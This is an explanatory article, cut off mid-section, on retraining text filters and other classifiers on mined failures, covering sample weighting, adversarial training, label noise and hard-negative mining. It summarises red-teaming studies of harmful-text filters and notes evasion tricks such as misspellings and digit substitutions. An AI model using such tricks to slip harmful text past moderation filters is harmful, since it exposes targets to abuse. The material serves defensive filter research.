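# Retraining classifiers on mined failures: how to weight, mix and schedule newly found errors

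## Background: training a classifier on its own mistakes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or harmful and harmless text. To build one, engineers collect examples, attach the correct category (the label) to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The finished classifier still gets some inputs wrong, however many examples it was trained on, and people or other programs can search for those inputs. Retraining on mined failures means labelling the errors found this way and adding them to the training data, in the hope that the next version will get them right.

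A mined failure is an input that the current model gets wrong, found by deliberate search and added to the training data with its correct label. Ordinary data, or clean data, are examples collected without looking for the model's errors. Training on mined failures began in face detection in the 1990s and is now routine for filters that block harmful text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes red-teaming, in which people attack a system to improve it, as a common way to repeatedly find and patch a model's weaknesses.

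### Score, threshold and loss

Most filters give each text a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the text is harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks every text that scores above it. A harmful text that gets through is a false negative, and a harmless text that the filter blocks is a false positive. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

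*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that rejected many harmless sentences in order to miss very few injurious ones. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and the filter had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. The team set the threshold so that an estimated injury chance of about 0.2% was enough to reject a sentence. On a test set of 100,033 continuations, their classifiers missed only 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injurious ones and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This rejection rate was acceptable because the language model could write another sentence, and human raters found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones. The operator of a public forum can't replace rejected text this way, because it belongs to a person who meant to post it.

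The harm a false positive does depends on whom it affects. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives a commercial example, in which an over-cautious filter keeps advertisements off benign pages. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) describes a more harmful case. Moderation systems that rely on toxicity scores have trouble telling racist slights from posts by people recalling slights they suffered, so they often penalise the users they exist to protect. The review of hate-speech filters in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) lists further triggers of false positives, including words such as "gay" and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. False negatives leave abuse visible to its targets, and they are easy to provoke. Spelling errors,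 digits in place of letters and shifted word boundaries have all caused them.

Training does not count these errors directly. It works on a loss, a number that measures how badly the score fits the label of one example. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

ℓ = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. At p = 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, at p = 0.5 it is 0.69, and at p = 0.05 it is 3.0. The training procedure nudges the internal numbers, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the average loss over all N examples, (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N)/N.

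That formula does not include the threshold. Ziegler and colleagues point out that cross-entropy falls by the same amount when a violent example's score rises from 50% to 100% as when it rises from 1% to 2%, since both changes double p. With a threshold of 2%, only the rise from 1% to 2% changes what the filter blocks. They designed some loss functions by hand to correct for this, but the resulting classifiers behaved very much like the old ones.

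### One round of the loop

The loop generally runs in rounds. In each round, searchers attack the current model, someone labels what they find, and the confirmed failures go into a growing store called the pool. The engineers then retrain on the pool together with the ordinary data, and the next round starts with the new model.

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, retrained a filter for offensive chat messages over three rounds. They trained the first model on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the model marked as safe. In each round, the team collected 1,000 successful messages and trained a new model on them and all the earlier data. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original model and the latest one.

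The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, so the filter became harder to fool, at least with single messages. About 18% of the offensive messages that workers wrote with no model to beat contained profanity, compared with 1.2% in the third adversarial round, where the offence lay more often in negation or figurative language. When workers instead wrote replies inside a conversation, where a message that is innocuous alone can be cruel in context, their average score rose to 2.89, even though they faced a newer model that had also learned from the third round's messages.

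Labelling takes care, because an attacker has a strong incentive to submit borderline text and call it harmful. In the first round of the hate-speech project by Vidgen and colleagues, which yielded 11,157 entries, experts reviewed 1,011 entries that a second annotator had objected to and threw out 385 as entirely incorrect. Mistakes that get past such checks leave wrong labels in the data, known as label noise, and the classifier learns those errors when it is retrained.

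The loop also differs from standard adversarial training, in which an algorithm makes a new worst-case change to each example at every training step. Mined failures stay in the pool, so the classifier trains on the same ones again later.

### False alarms as training examples

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, built a program to find faces in photographs. It moved a small window across the picture, at every position and many sizes, and classified each window as a face or not. They had only 1,067 faces to train on, which they expanded to 4,150 by adding mirrored and slightly rotated copies. Non-faces were too plentiful, because every window that does not frame a face counts as one, and a handful of pictures supplied more than they could use.

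They used a procedure they called "boot-strap". They started with a small set of non-faces, trained the classifier, ran it on random images, and added every window it mistook for a face to the training set as a non-face. Then they trained again. They expected these examples to steer the classifier away from its current mistakes. By the end they had 43,166 non-faces, and the system found 96.3% of the faces in a set of 301 good-quality portraits, with 3 false alarms. Their experiments varied the type of classifier and the way it measured similarity, but did not compare the mined non-faces with an equal number of random ones, so the result does not show how much the mining contributed.

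In one of those experiments, a simpler classifier, which gives each new window the category of the most similar stored example, found only 65.1% of the faces in the same portraits. Sung and Poggio attributed this to having ten non-face examples for every face: a new face close to the boundary between the two groups was likely to have a non-face as its nearest neighbour. The neural network coped with the same imbalance, so the harm it causes depends partly on the kind of classifier.

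Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, soon applied the method to a neural network. They began with 1,000 images of random pixels as non-faces, then ran the network over photographs of scenery and added up to 250 randomly chosen false detections to the training set at each step. In a typical run, they chose about 8,000 windows out of 146,212,178, or roughly one in 18,000. Because the scenery contained no faces, every detection was a mistake and no one had to label it by hand. People who mine the failures of a text filter rarely have data that they know in advance contains only negatives.

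In object detection, the practice spread under the name of hard negative mining. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace it at least as far back as Sung and Poggio, then through the pedestrian detector of Dalal and Triggs and the work of Felzenszwalb and colleagues. They explain that detection badly needed it because a detector that scans every window may face 100,000 background examples for every object. *Learning detectors quickly using structured covariance matrices* (2014) describes the common recipe, in which each round searches the whole training set with the previous detector and adds the strongest false positives, whereas Rowley and colleagues had chosen false positives at random.

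Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that a form of the loop reaches the best solution for the entire dataset, but the proof applies only to support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. Shrivastava and colleagues note that engineers usually ran the loop just once for other models and had no proof that it would converge. Current text filters are neural networks, so the proof does not cover them.

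### 1,600 failures among 160,000 examples

Suppose a filter for harmful text was trained on 160,000 ordinary examples. People looking for its mistakes have since found 1,600 texts that it gets wrong, and its makers have labelled them correctly. These round numbers are realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues' first round had 1,492 hand-written failures in a training set of 166,210 snippets, or 0.9%.

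If the makers simply add the 1,600 mined failures to the other 160,000 examples, the failures make up just under 1% of the data. Training processes the data in small batches, and with 32 examples per batch, about three in four batches would contain no mined failures.

The failures still influence training, because examples that the model gets badly wrong have a large loss. Suppose the ordinary examples have an average loss of 0.05 and the failures an average of 3.0. The ordinary examples then contribute 160,000 × 0.05 = 8,000 to the total loss and the failures 1,600 × 3.0 = 4,800, so 1% of the examples account for more than a third of the total. Their influence is limited, however. A change to the model that cured every failure would still raise the overall average if it added more than 0.03 to the average loss on ordinary examples, so minimizing the average loss would rule it out. The influence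 of the failures also fades early. Once the model assigns a probability of 50% to the correct label for each failure, their total loss is down to about 1,100, and improving on them further would reduce the total loss only slightly.

The obvious remedy is to give the failures more weight, for instance by repeating them. With a hundred copies of each, the failures would make up half the training data, which raises two new concerns.

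One risk is that the classifier memorises the failures. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier with 304 million parameters, and a model of that size could plausibly store 1,600 texts nearly word for word. Recognising the exact wording lowers the loss just as well as learning the trick behind it, but doesn't help against the next attacker who uses the trick in other words. This argument rests on how training works, and their observations neither confirm nor refute it. They worried that ordinary data would swamp their hand-written failures, so they included the failures 3 to 5 times as often as before, with a single snippet appearing up to 25 times, and saw almost no effect on performance. They did not measure the effect rigorously, and 25 appearances is well short of 100.

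The other worry is that training on the failures makes the classifier worse on other texts. Searchers who attack a filter mostly look for harmful texts that it misses, so the pool of failures may contain hardly any harmless ones. If a tenth of the 160,000 ordinary examples are harmful, adding a hundred copies of 1,600 harmful failures raises the harmful share of the data from 10% to 55%. A classifier trained on this mixture will tend to label too many texts as harmful.

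Something like this happened to Dinan and colleagues, even though they added nine safe messages for every offensive one to keep the proportions steady. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the share of offensive comments that their filter caught rose from 81.5% to 86.1% over the three rounds, but its precision, the share of flagged comments that were offensive, fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. A model trained on the same number of offensive messages, written without trying to fool a filter, still had a precision of 82.2%, so extra data alone does not explain the drop. Part of the drop may come from tuning, since the team selected models for their performance on the adversarial messages. The added safe messages may also have contributed, because they were friendly small talk, which probably taught the model little about heated but acceptable comments.

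The makers of the filter have to decide how much each failure should count. They can multiply its loss by a factor, called the sample weight, or show it several times per pass through the data, which is called oversampling. They also have to choose the mixing rate, which is the share of training examples, counted with repeats, that are mined failures. This rate depends on the weight, the size of the pool, and the amount of ordinary data. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, removed one ordinary snippet for every failure they added. Finally, the makers have to decide when to retrain.

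Projects differ widely in how they weight, mix and schedule newly found errors. Vidgen and colleagues used performance on held-out data to choose how many times to repeat each round's training entries. They repeated the first round's entries 5 times and the second's 100 times, and did not repeat the third's. A hundred copies of the second round's entries come to about 800,000, well above the 468,928 entries the project started with, although not every entry in a round had fooled the model. Dinan and colleagues retrained after every 1,000 messages. Shrivastava and colleagues' detector selects its highest-loss image regions afresh in every batch, so the search for errors never lags more than one training step behind the model.

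## Standard adversarial training and retraining on a stored pool

Standard adversarial training makes fresh worst-case changes to ordinary examples at every step. Researchers developed it mostly on image classifiers, because changes too small for a person to notice can make them give wrong answers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared adversarial training to hard example mining among slightly altered copies of the training data.

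They also included a comparison with random examples, which Sung and Poggio had left out. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and tested them on digits with small worst-case changes to the pixels. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on deliberately chosen changes cut the error rate to 17.9%.

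### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of the method as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a training example, y is its label, θ is the model's parameters, and L is the loss. The change to the example is δ, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most for each example. In the outer part, training adjusts θ to lower the average of these losses.

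If the worst loss for an input is small, no allowed change to that input can fool the model. A pool of mined failures can't guarantee this, but the guarantee covers only the changes in S. For images, S usually allows each pixel to change by at most a fixed amount, ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

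### One step of projected gradient descent

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm searches for it. The usual search is projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) ).

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and α is the size of the step. The projection Π moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the edge.

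With ε = 8, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 may range from 92 to 108. The search starts at a random point in that range, say 105. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, a step of α = 2 takes it to 107. A second step in the same direction would take it to 109, so the projection moves it back to 108. Each step changes all the pixels at once. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps for each CIFAR-10 image, then trained the network on the altered image with the original label. When the same image came up again, the search started over from a new random point and used the updated network.

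The search could miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Another gradient-based search is therefore unlikely to do much better, although the result doesn't rule out a rare point with a much higher loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues had used the fast gradient sign method, a search that needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, a network trained on these one-step examples fits the narrow set of changes that the method produces and has no resistance to projected gradient descent. So fresh examples aren't enough to stop a classifier from learning only the failures it was shown, because the search also has to be varied and strong enough.

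### How much clean data to keep

Adversarial training also requires choosing how to weight clean and altered examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the loss on each clean example and the loss on its altered copy equal weights of 0.5. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. The error rate of a large network on clean digits even fell, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

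Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean examples and trained only on altered ones. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, but the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES, which keeps the clean loss and adds a penalty:

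min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term penalizes errors on clean examples. The second grows with the difference between the model's output on an example and its output on the worst nearby copy. The weight β (1/λ in the paper's notation) sets the balance between the two terms. Because the second term does not use the label y, engineers can also apply it to unlabelled data.

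Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten values of β. Accuracy was 91.3% on clean images and 26.5% under attack at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 therefore increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 added 6 points under attack and lost 5 on clean images. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. On the architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES with β = 6 reached 56.6% under attack and 84.9% on clean images, compared with their 47.0% and 87.3%.

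These settings are a poor guide to the mixing rate for mined failures. In adversarial training, every ordinary example has an altered copy, so a half-and-half mixture has the same topics and the same proportion of each category as the clean data. Repeating a small pool of mostly harmful texts until it fills half the data changes both the topics and the proportions.

### How the two methods differ

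| | Standard adversarial training | Retraining on a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Made for the current model and used once | Found against an earlier model and reused |
| Allowed inputs | Small changes to training examples | Anything a searcher can find or write |
| Labels | Copied from the original example | Judged anew |
| Cost | Several extra passes through the model at every step | Search and labelling once, then the same as ordinary data |
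| Coverage | One kind of change, around every training example | Many kinds of input, but only where people searched |

Copying the label is safe when a small change can't alter the right answer. Moving each pixel by 8 out of 255 won't turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, checked 100 examples from TextFooler, a program that attacks text classifiers by swapping words for similar ones, and found that 51% still had the right label. In one example from the paper, TextFooler had changed the "director" of a film to its "headmaster", so the sentence no longer followed from the passage it was about, but it was still labelled as following.

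The risk depends on the task. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) replaced words in film reviews with synonyms, such as "boredom" with "ennui". Crowdworkers' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive or negative fell from 92% to 90%. On news articles, where the attack replaced a larger share of the words, their accuracy at naming the topic fell from 90% to 81%.

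Most of the expense of adversarial training is computing time. A seven-step search needs seven passes through the network before the pass that updates it. Zhang and colleagues put the usual slowdown at more than ten times, though they cite newer algorithms that avoid most of it. With a stored pool, the main expense is paying people to write attacks and check labels. Once a failure is in the pool, training on it takes no more computation than training on any other example.

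The strongest argument for a pool is the range of errors it can cover. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) attacked digit classifiers that were mathematically proven to resist small changes to most test images. They tuned an image generator to draw new digits that a classifier would misclassify, without starting from any existing image. For one of these classifiers, crowdworkers checked the misclassified digits and on average saw the intended digit in 80% of them. The proof gave no protection because the generator was not restricted to small changes.

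### Why stored examples go stale

An input is a mined failure only for the model that misclassified it. Retraining moves the boundary between the classes until most of the old failures lie on the correct side. Their loss is then small, so they contribute little to further training, while attackers search near the new boundary.

Mądry and colleagues found a large gap on CIFAR-10. When they aimed a seven-step attack at a copy of their network that had only had ordinary training, the adversarially trained network classified 86.0% of the images correctly, almost as many as without any attack. When they aimed the same attack at the adversarially trained network itself, its accuracy was 50.0%, so testing it only on attacks against the copy would have greatly overstated its robustness.

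In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on digits, attacks aimed at the original network made the adversarially trained network misclassify 19.6% of digits, slightly more than the 17.9% for fresh attacks. This is an apparent counterexample to the idea that old attacks become less effective after retraining, but the experiment used one-step attacks, which are a weak test of a network trained on them. A stronger search might have found many more errors than the fresh attacks did.

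Dunn and colleagues tested retraining on a pool. In each round they tuned their generator against the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training data, and continued training until the classifier got almost all of the data right. Then they tuned the generator again from its original starting point. In each of the first few rounds, more than 80% of the retuned generator's images fooled the retrained classifier. The same was true 30 rounds in, when the pool would have held about 2.4 million images. They concluded that the classifier may have learned to resist the earlier kinds of attack, but the generator could still produce new ones. Some of the images probably had wrong labels, which may have made the classifier's task harder.

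Failures written by people seem to stay useful for training longer. Sinha and colleagues measured how often held-out, correctly labeled human attacks still fooled BERT-Large as its training data grew. The success rate of the first round's attacks fell from 78% to 56% after the classifier had trained on other attacks from that round, and to 47% after it had also trained on the second round's. The first round's attacks were therefore still useful for training, but this also means that the classifier had failed to learn much of what the attacks had in common.

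### Comparisons on text

Meng and Wattenhofer regenerated their synonym attacks in every epoch (full pass through the training data), added the successful ones to the training set and continued training. Before this training, the attack fooled their two film-review classifiers on 96% and 99% of the reviews they had classified correctly, while changing only about 3% of the words. The attack's success rate gradually fell during training, but so did accuracy on unaltered film reviews, which had started at 88.5% for one classifier and 85.7% for the other. They saw no such loss on news articles. The loss in clean accuracy therefore varies between text tasks, as it did between photographs and digits.

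Resistance to synonyms is weak evidence of resistance to human attackers, who can rewrite a whole sentence. Sinha and colleagues compared how well several ways of making extra training examples prepared a classifier for later human attacks. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it, or does neither. People had written attacks on such classifiers in three rounds. The team trained BERT-Large on ordinary data and the 16,946 training attacks from the first round, then added machine-made examples and tested it on held-out attacks from all three rounds.

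Two of the generators imitated the human attackers. For the first, called direct imitation, the team trained a language model on the human attacks to write a new statement for a given passage and label. The second also used a small classifier to steer the wording towards the intended label. BERT-Attack replaces individual words, as TextFooler does, but takes the replacements from a language model.

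| Added to the first round's human attacks | Round 1 accuracy | Round 2 accuracy | Round 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitation with steering | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, so even the best results are modest. Imitation raised accuracy on both later rounds by 7 to 11 points, while the word-swapping programs added at most 2 points on the third round and lowered accuracy on the other two. Training the same imitators on ordinary data instead of human attacks removed most or all of the benefit, so the gain came mainly from copying real failures rather than simply from having more text.

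The team made the TextFooler examples as a fixed set, 50 for each human attack, and did not renew them as the classifier changed, so this is not quite a comparison between a pool and standard adversarial training. The classifier trained on them also scored only 13% and 7% on two sets of ordinary test data, far below guessing, which suggests that the wrong labels had taught it systematically wrong answers. A better automatic attack might have come closer to imitation.

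The results on hate speech data from Vidgen and colleagues are less clear. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Imitation with steering raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on the round it had copied. On the two later rounds, AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but the standard errors were about 0.02, so both gains could be chance.

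Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of examples from direct imitation. Accuracy on the first round rose from 36.5% with 1,000 generated examples to 48.2% with 850,000, or about 50 for every human attack. With 1.6 million it fell to 43.9%, and accuracy on both later rounds dropped too. They call this finding inconclusive. The decline could come from wrong labels as well as from overfitting to the generator's style. In the run with 850,000 examples, the classifier usually performed best after seeing about 30% of them, or roughly 15 per human attack, so 50 is not a recommended ratio.

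Accuracy on one set of ordinary data also fell, from 86% to 77% when the classifier trained on the human attacks, and to 66% when it trained on steered imitations as well. Every human attack in these tests dated from the original project, and no one tried to fool the retrained classifiers, so the experiment may overstate how well they would hold up against people who could adapt their attacks.

### Perturbing embeddings and hidden layers

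Projected gradient descent can't work on words directly, since there is nothing a small step away from "boredom". But a language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the algorithm can make small changes to those. This is embedding-space adversarial training. Latent adversarial training changes the numbers that the model computes in its later, hidden layers. If h(x) stands for the numbers at the chosen layer and g for the rest of the model, the objective becomes

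min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ].

Both versions avoid the slow search through possible word swaps. However, the altered numbers may not correspond to any sentence, in which case no one can read the example to check its label, and attackers may be unable to produce it. Such an example is also unsuitable for a pool of labelled texts.

Before current language models existed, Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial changes to hidden layers in image networks and described the evidence as inconsistent. An earlier team had found that changing hidden layers improved ordinary accuracy more than changing the input did. In Goodfellow and colleagues' own experiments, the hidden-layer values in many networks grew so large that a change of fixed size no longer mattered. Rotating the values instead of adding to them prevented this but improved ordinary accuracy much less. The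 allowed change therefore has to stay large relative to the values it alters. Sinha and colleagues' poor results with word-swapping don't settle whether the approach works for text, because they altered words and not embeddings.

### When the methods can be combined

A mined failure is a labelled input, so an algorithm can make worst-case changes to it during training. This requires access to the model's gradients and a kind of change that keeps the label correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) contains a formula that could serve as a template. It gives ordinary examples a total weight of 1 − λ and extra inputs a total weight of λ, and applies the TRADES penalty to both. With mined failures as the extra inputs, λ would set how much the pool counts, and β, the weight of the penalty, would set how strongly the model has to resist small changes.

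The formula takes the labels for its extra inputs from an earlier model. Mined failures would need human labels instead, because they are inputs that an earlier model got wrong. The penalty pulls the model's answers on nearby inputs towards its answer on the example itself, so as long as that answer is wrong, the penalty spreads the mistake to the nearby inputs. It would make sense to train on the new failures in the ordinary way first and add the penalty once the model gets most of them right.

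The penalty is unsuitable for some pools. The hate-speech data contain many pairs in which annotators made a small edit to reverse the label. One pair differs mainly in the word "glad", which turns a complaint about a workplace that doesn't cater for disabled people into an attack on them. If the allowed changes are large enough to turn one sentence into the other, the penalty pushes the classifier to give both the same score, even though the pair is meant to teach it to tell them apart.

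## Which failures to add: severity, correct labels and variety

A pool can hold any input that a searcher finds, but some failures are worth far more than others. The exact text of a mined failure rarely turns up again, so most of the benefit of training on it comes from other inputs that the same fix would cure. A rough measure of a failure's worth is

value = harm × frequency,

where harm is the damage each time the error happens, and frequency is how often it, or another error that the same fix would cure, will happen while the filter is in use.

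Suppose a filter misses a sarcastic insult that does 1 unit of harm, and similar insults get through 200 times a month. It also misses a death threat with digits in place of some letters. Such threats do 50 units of harm each and get through 10 times a month. Catching the insults would prevent 200 units of harm a month, and catching the threats would prevent 500, even though the threats are 20 times rarer. In practice these numbers would be guesses. Frequency is especially hard to guess because attackers control it, and a trick that one person found this month may be common next month.

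Ranking failures by loss is convenient because the training program already computes it, but loss doesn't measure severity. A trivial insult and a death threat have the same loss if the model gave both a 5% chance of being harmful. The top of the ranking also tends to fill up with texts that have a wrong label or no clear one. Searchers add more borderline texts when their instructions reward a low score. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes most of its contractors' attacks as borderline for this reason, and recommends training on the most egregious failures instead.

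### When half of the failures are label errors

Suppose engineers run a model over 100,000 labelled examples and collect every case where its answer differs from the label. The model errs on 1% of the examples, and 1% of the labels are wrong. The model gets 990 of the 99,000 correctly labelled examples wrong. It also gets 990 of the 1,000 mislabelled examples right, so its answers differ from those labels too. Half of the 1,980 collected cases are therefore labelling errors rather than model failures.

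This assumes two categories, and model errors that are independent of the label errors. If e is the model's error rate and η the share of wrong labels, the share of noise among the disagreements is

η(1 − e) / [η(1 − e) + e(1 − η)].

If 1% of labels are wrong, those labels cause 16% of the disagreements between the model and the labels when the model errs on 5% of examples, and 91% when it errs on 0.1%. Failures mined from these disagreements therefore become less trustworthy as the model improves. Texts that people write to fool the model have a similar problem, because a harmless text that its writer labels harmful counts as fooling the model whenever the model correctly classifies it as harmless.

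Giving the failures more weight makes this worse. Wrong labels make up 1% of the original data. They make up 8.4% of the total weight if the engineers count each of the 1,980 disagreements 10 times, and 25% if they count each one 50 times.

Checking the labels first takes fairly little work, because only the 1,980 disagreements need it. If one person relabels them all and errs on 5%, the number of wrong labels falls from 990 to about 99. Alternatively, two people could label each text, with a third to break ties, as Ziegler and colleagues arranged for attacks on their final classifiers. If each person also errs on 5% and their errors are independent, this takes about 4,150 judgements and leaves about 14 wrong labels. The extra labelling removes only about one wrong label per 25 judgements, compared with one per 2 for the first person, but it may still be worthwhile if each failure will count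 50 times.

Extra labellers help much less with ambiguous texts. If each person has a 30% chance of getting a text wrong, a majority vote among three people is still wrong 22% of the time. It is probably better to leave such texts out, or to write a clearer rule and label them again.

### Mislabelled passages in search

Label noise can be severe in retrieval, where models search a large collection for passages that answer a question. MS MARCO, a standard training set built from questions in Bing's search logs, has 8.8 million passages, but on average only 1.1 are labeled relevant to each question. Engineers mine hard negatives by taking passages that a model ranks near the top but that lack this label. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) checked such passages by hand and found that 70% were relevant. For one question examined in *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022), 45 of the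 top 50 results were relevant. Retrieval researchers call relevant passages that lack the label false negatives, although the error is in the label and not in the model's answer.

Qu and colleagues filtered the passages with a slower, more accurate model that reads the question and the passage together, keeping only those it confidently judged irrelevant. *Condenser* (2021) reports that this filtering takes thousands of times as much computation as the mining itself, and that RocketQA performs much worse without it. But the retriever in *Condenser* improved when it trained on unfiltered hard negatives, possibly because a better retriever finds better negatives. Filtering is therefore not always necessary, even when many labels are wrong.

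Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, compared removing the mislabelled passages with correcting their labels. They used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, to look for relevant passages among the hard negatives, then used the more reliable GPT-4o to check the training questions it had flagged. They found at least one mislabelled passage for more than half of the MS MARCO questions. They then trained retrievers on different versions of the data and scored them by nDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ranked on a scale from 0 to 1.

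| Treatment of mislabelled passages | E5, all 16 test sets | E5, 7 test sets unlike the training data | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 |
| Whole training question discarded | 0.506 | 0.423 | not given |
| Only the passages discarded | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Passages relabelled as relevant | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 |

Discarding the mislabelled passages made little difference, while relabelling them helped both models. The gain therefore probably came more from the new relevant examples than from removing noise. For a text filter, this suggests correcting a wrong label and keeping the text. The corrected example then belongs with the ordinary data, because the model had already classified it correctly.

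Most of the improvement came from the cheap model's labels. With those labels alone, E5 scored 0.514 across all 16 test sets, but only 0.437 on the seven unfamiliar ones. Thakur and colleagues discarded questions with more than seven mislabelled passages, such as "what color is amber urine?", because these were probably ambiguous.

### Semi-hard negatives

Engineers can also avoid many wrong labels by skipping the hardest examples. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, which picks negatives that the model ranks near the relevant passages, so that they are neither too easy nor too hard.

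Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, had used a similar rule for recognising faces. Their network turns each photograph into a list of 128 numbers, which gives its position in a space where photographs of the same person should lie close together. It trains on three photographs at a time: an anchor, a positive (the same person) and a negative (someone else). If d is the squared distance between two photographs, training aims for

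d(anchor, positive) + α < d(anchor, negative),

with a margin α of 0.2. A semi-hard negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. If the positive is at 0.5, a negative at 0.6 is semi-hard. One at 0.9 already meets the goal and has no loss, while one at 0.3 is a real error, since the network has placed a stranger closer than the same person.

Schroff and colleagues searched for hard negatives only within batches of about 1,800 photographs, because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the hardest negatives from the whole training set. They also avoided the hardest negatives within each batch, because using them could make the network collapse early in training and give every photograph the same position.

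*Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) tested semi-hard selection on photographs of products. With one loss function, the photograph closest to a test image showed the same product 30.1% of the time after training on randomly chosen pairs, and 49.4% after training on semi-hard ones. With another loss function, the figures were 37.5% and 61.0%. The paper doesn't report results for the hardest negatives, so the experiment shows only that semi-hard examples beat random ones. Wu and colleagues also point out that semi-hard selection can run out of examples, after which the network stops improving. Their method, which draws negatives from a wide range of distances, reached 61.7% with the second loss function.

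Collapse may come from a flaw in the loss function. Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, explain that when the anchor and the negative are very close, pulling the anchor towards the positive drags the negative along with it. For these hard cases, they removed the pull and only pushed the negative away. In a task of recognising hotels from photographs, a network trained with the new loss and the hardest negatives ranked the right hotel first 29.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the usual loss with semi-hard negatives. On four other datasets, where fewer hard cases arose, the gain was 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points.

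A text filter can't copy the semi-hard rule directly. Semi-hard negatives are cases that the network already ranks correctly, but by too small a margin, so the same rule would throw out every mined failure. Collapse is also a danger specific to training on distances between examples, and a filter usually learns each text's label separately. Wrong labels are a problem for filters too, but checking the labels deals with this without discarding the hardest real failures.

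### Learnable and not yet learnt

RHO-LOSS, a method from Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, uses a second model to separate the useful high-loss examples from the rest. Engineers first train this model, which can be small, on data held out from the main training set. Each example then gets the score

(loss under the current model) − (loss under the held-out model).

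At each training step, the program draws a large random batch, computes the scores and trains on the top tenth.

Suppose the current model has a loss of 3.0 on two examples. The first has a correct label, and the held-out model has a loss of 0.4 on it, so it scores 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6. The second has a wrong label. Nothing in the held-out data would lead a model to predict that label, so the held-out model also has a loss of about 3.0, and the score is close to zero. An example that the current model has already learnt can't score high either, because the current model's loss on it is already low.

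Mindermann and colleagues compared RHO-LOSS with random selection and with picking the examples with the highest loss. In some runs they switched 10% of the labels at random.

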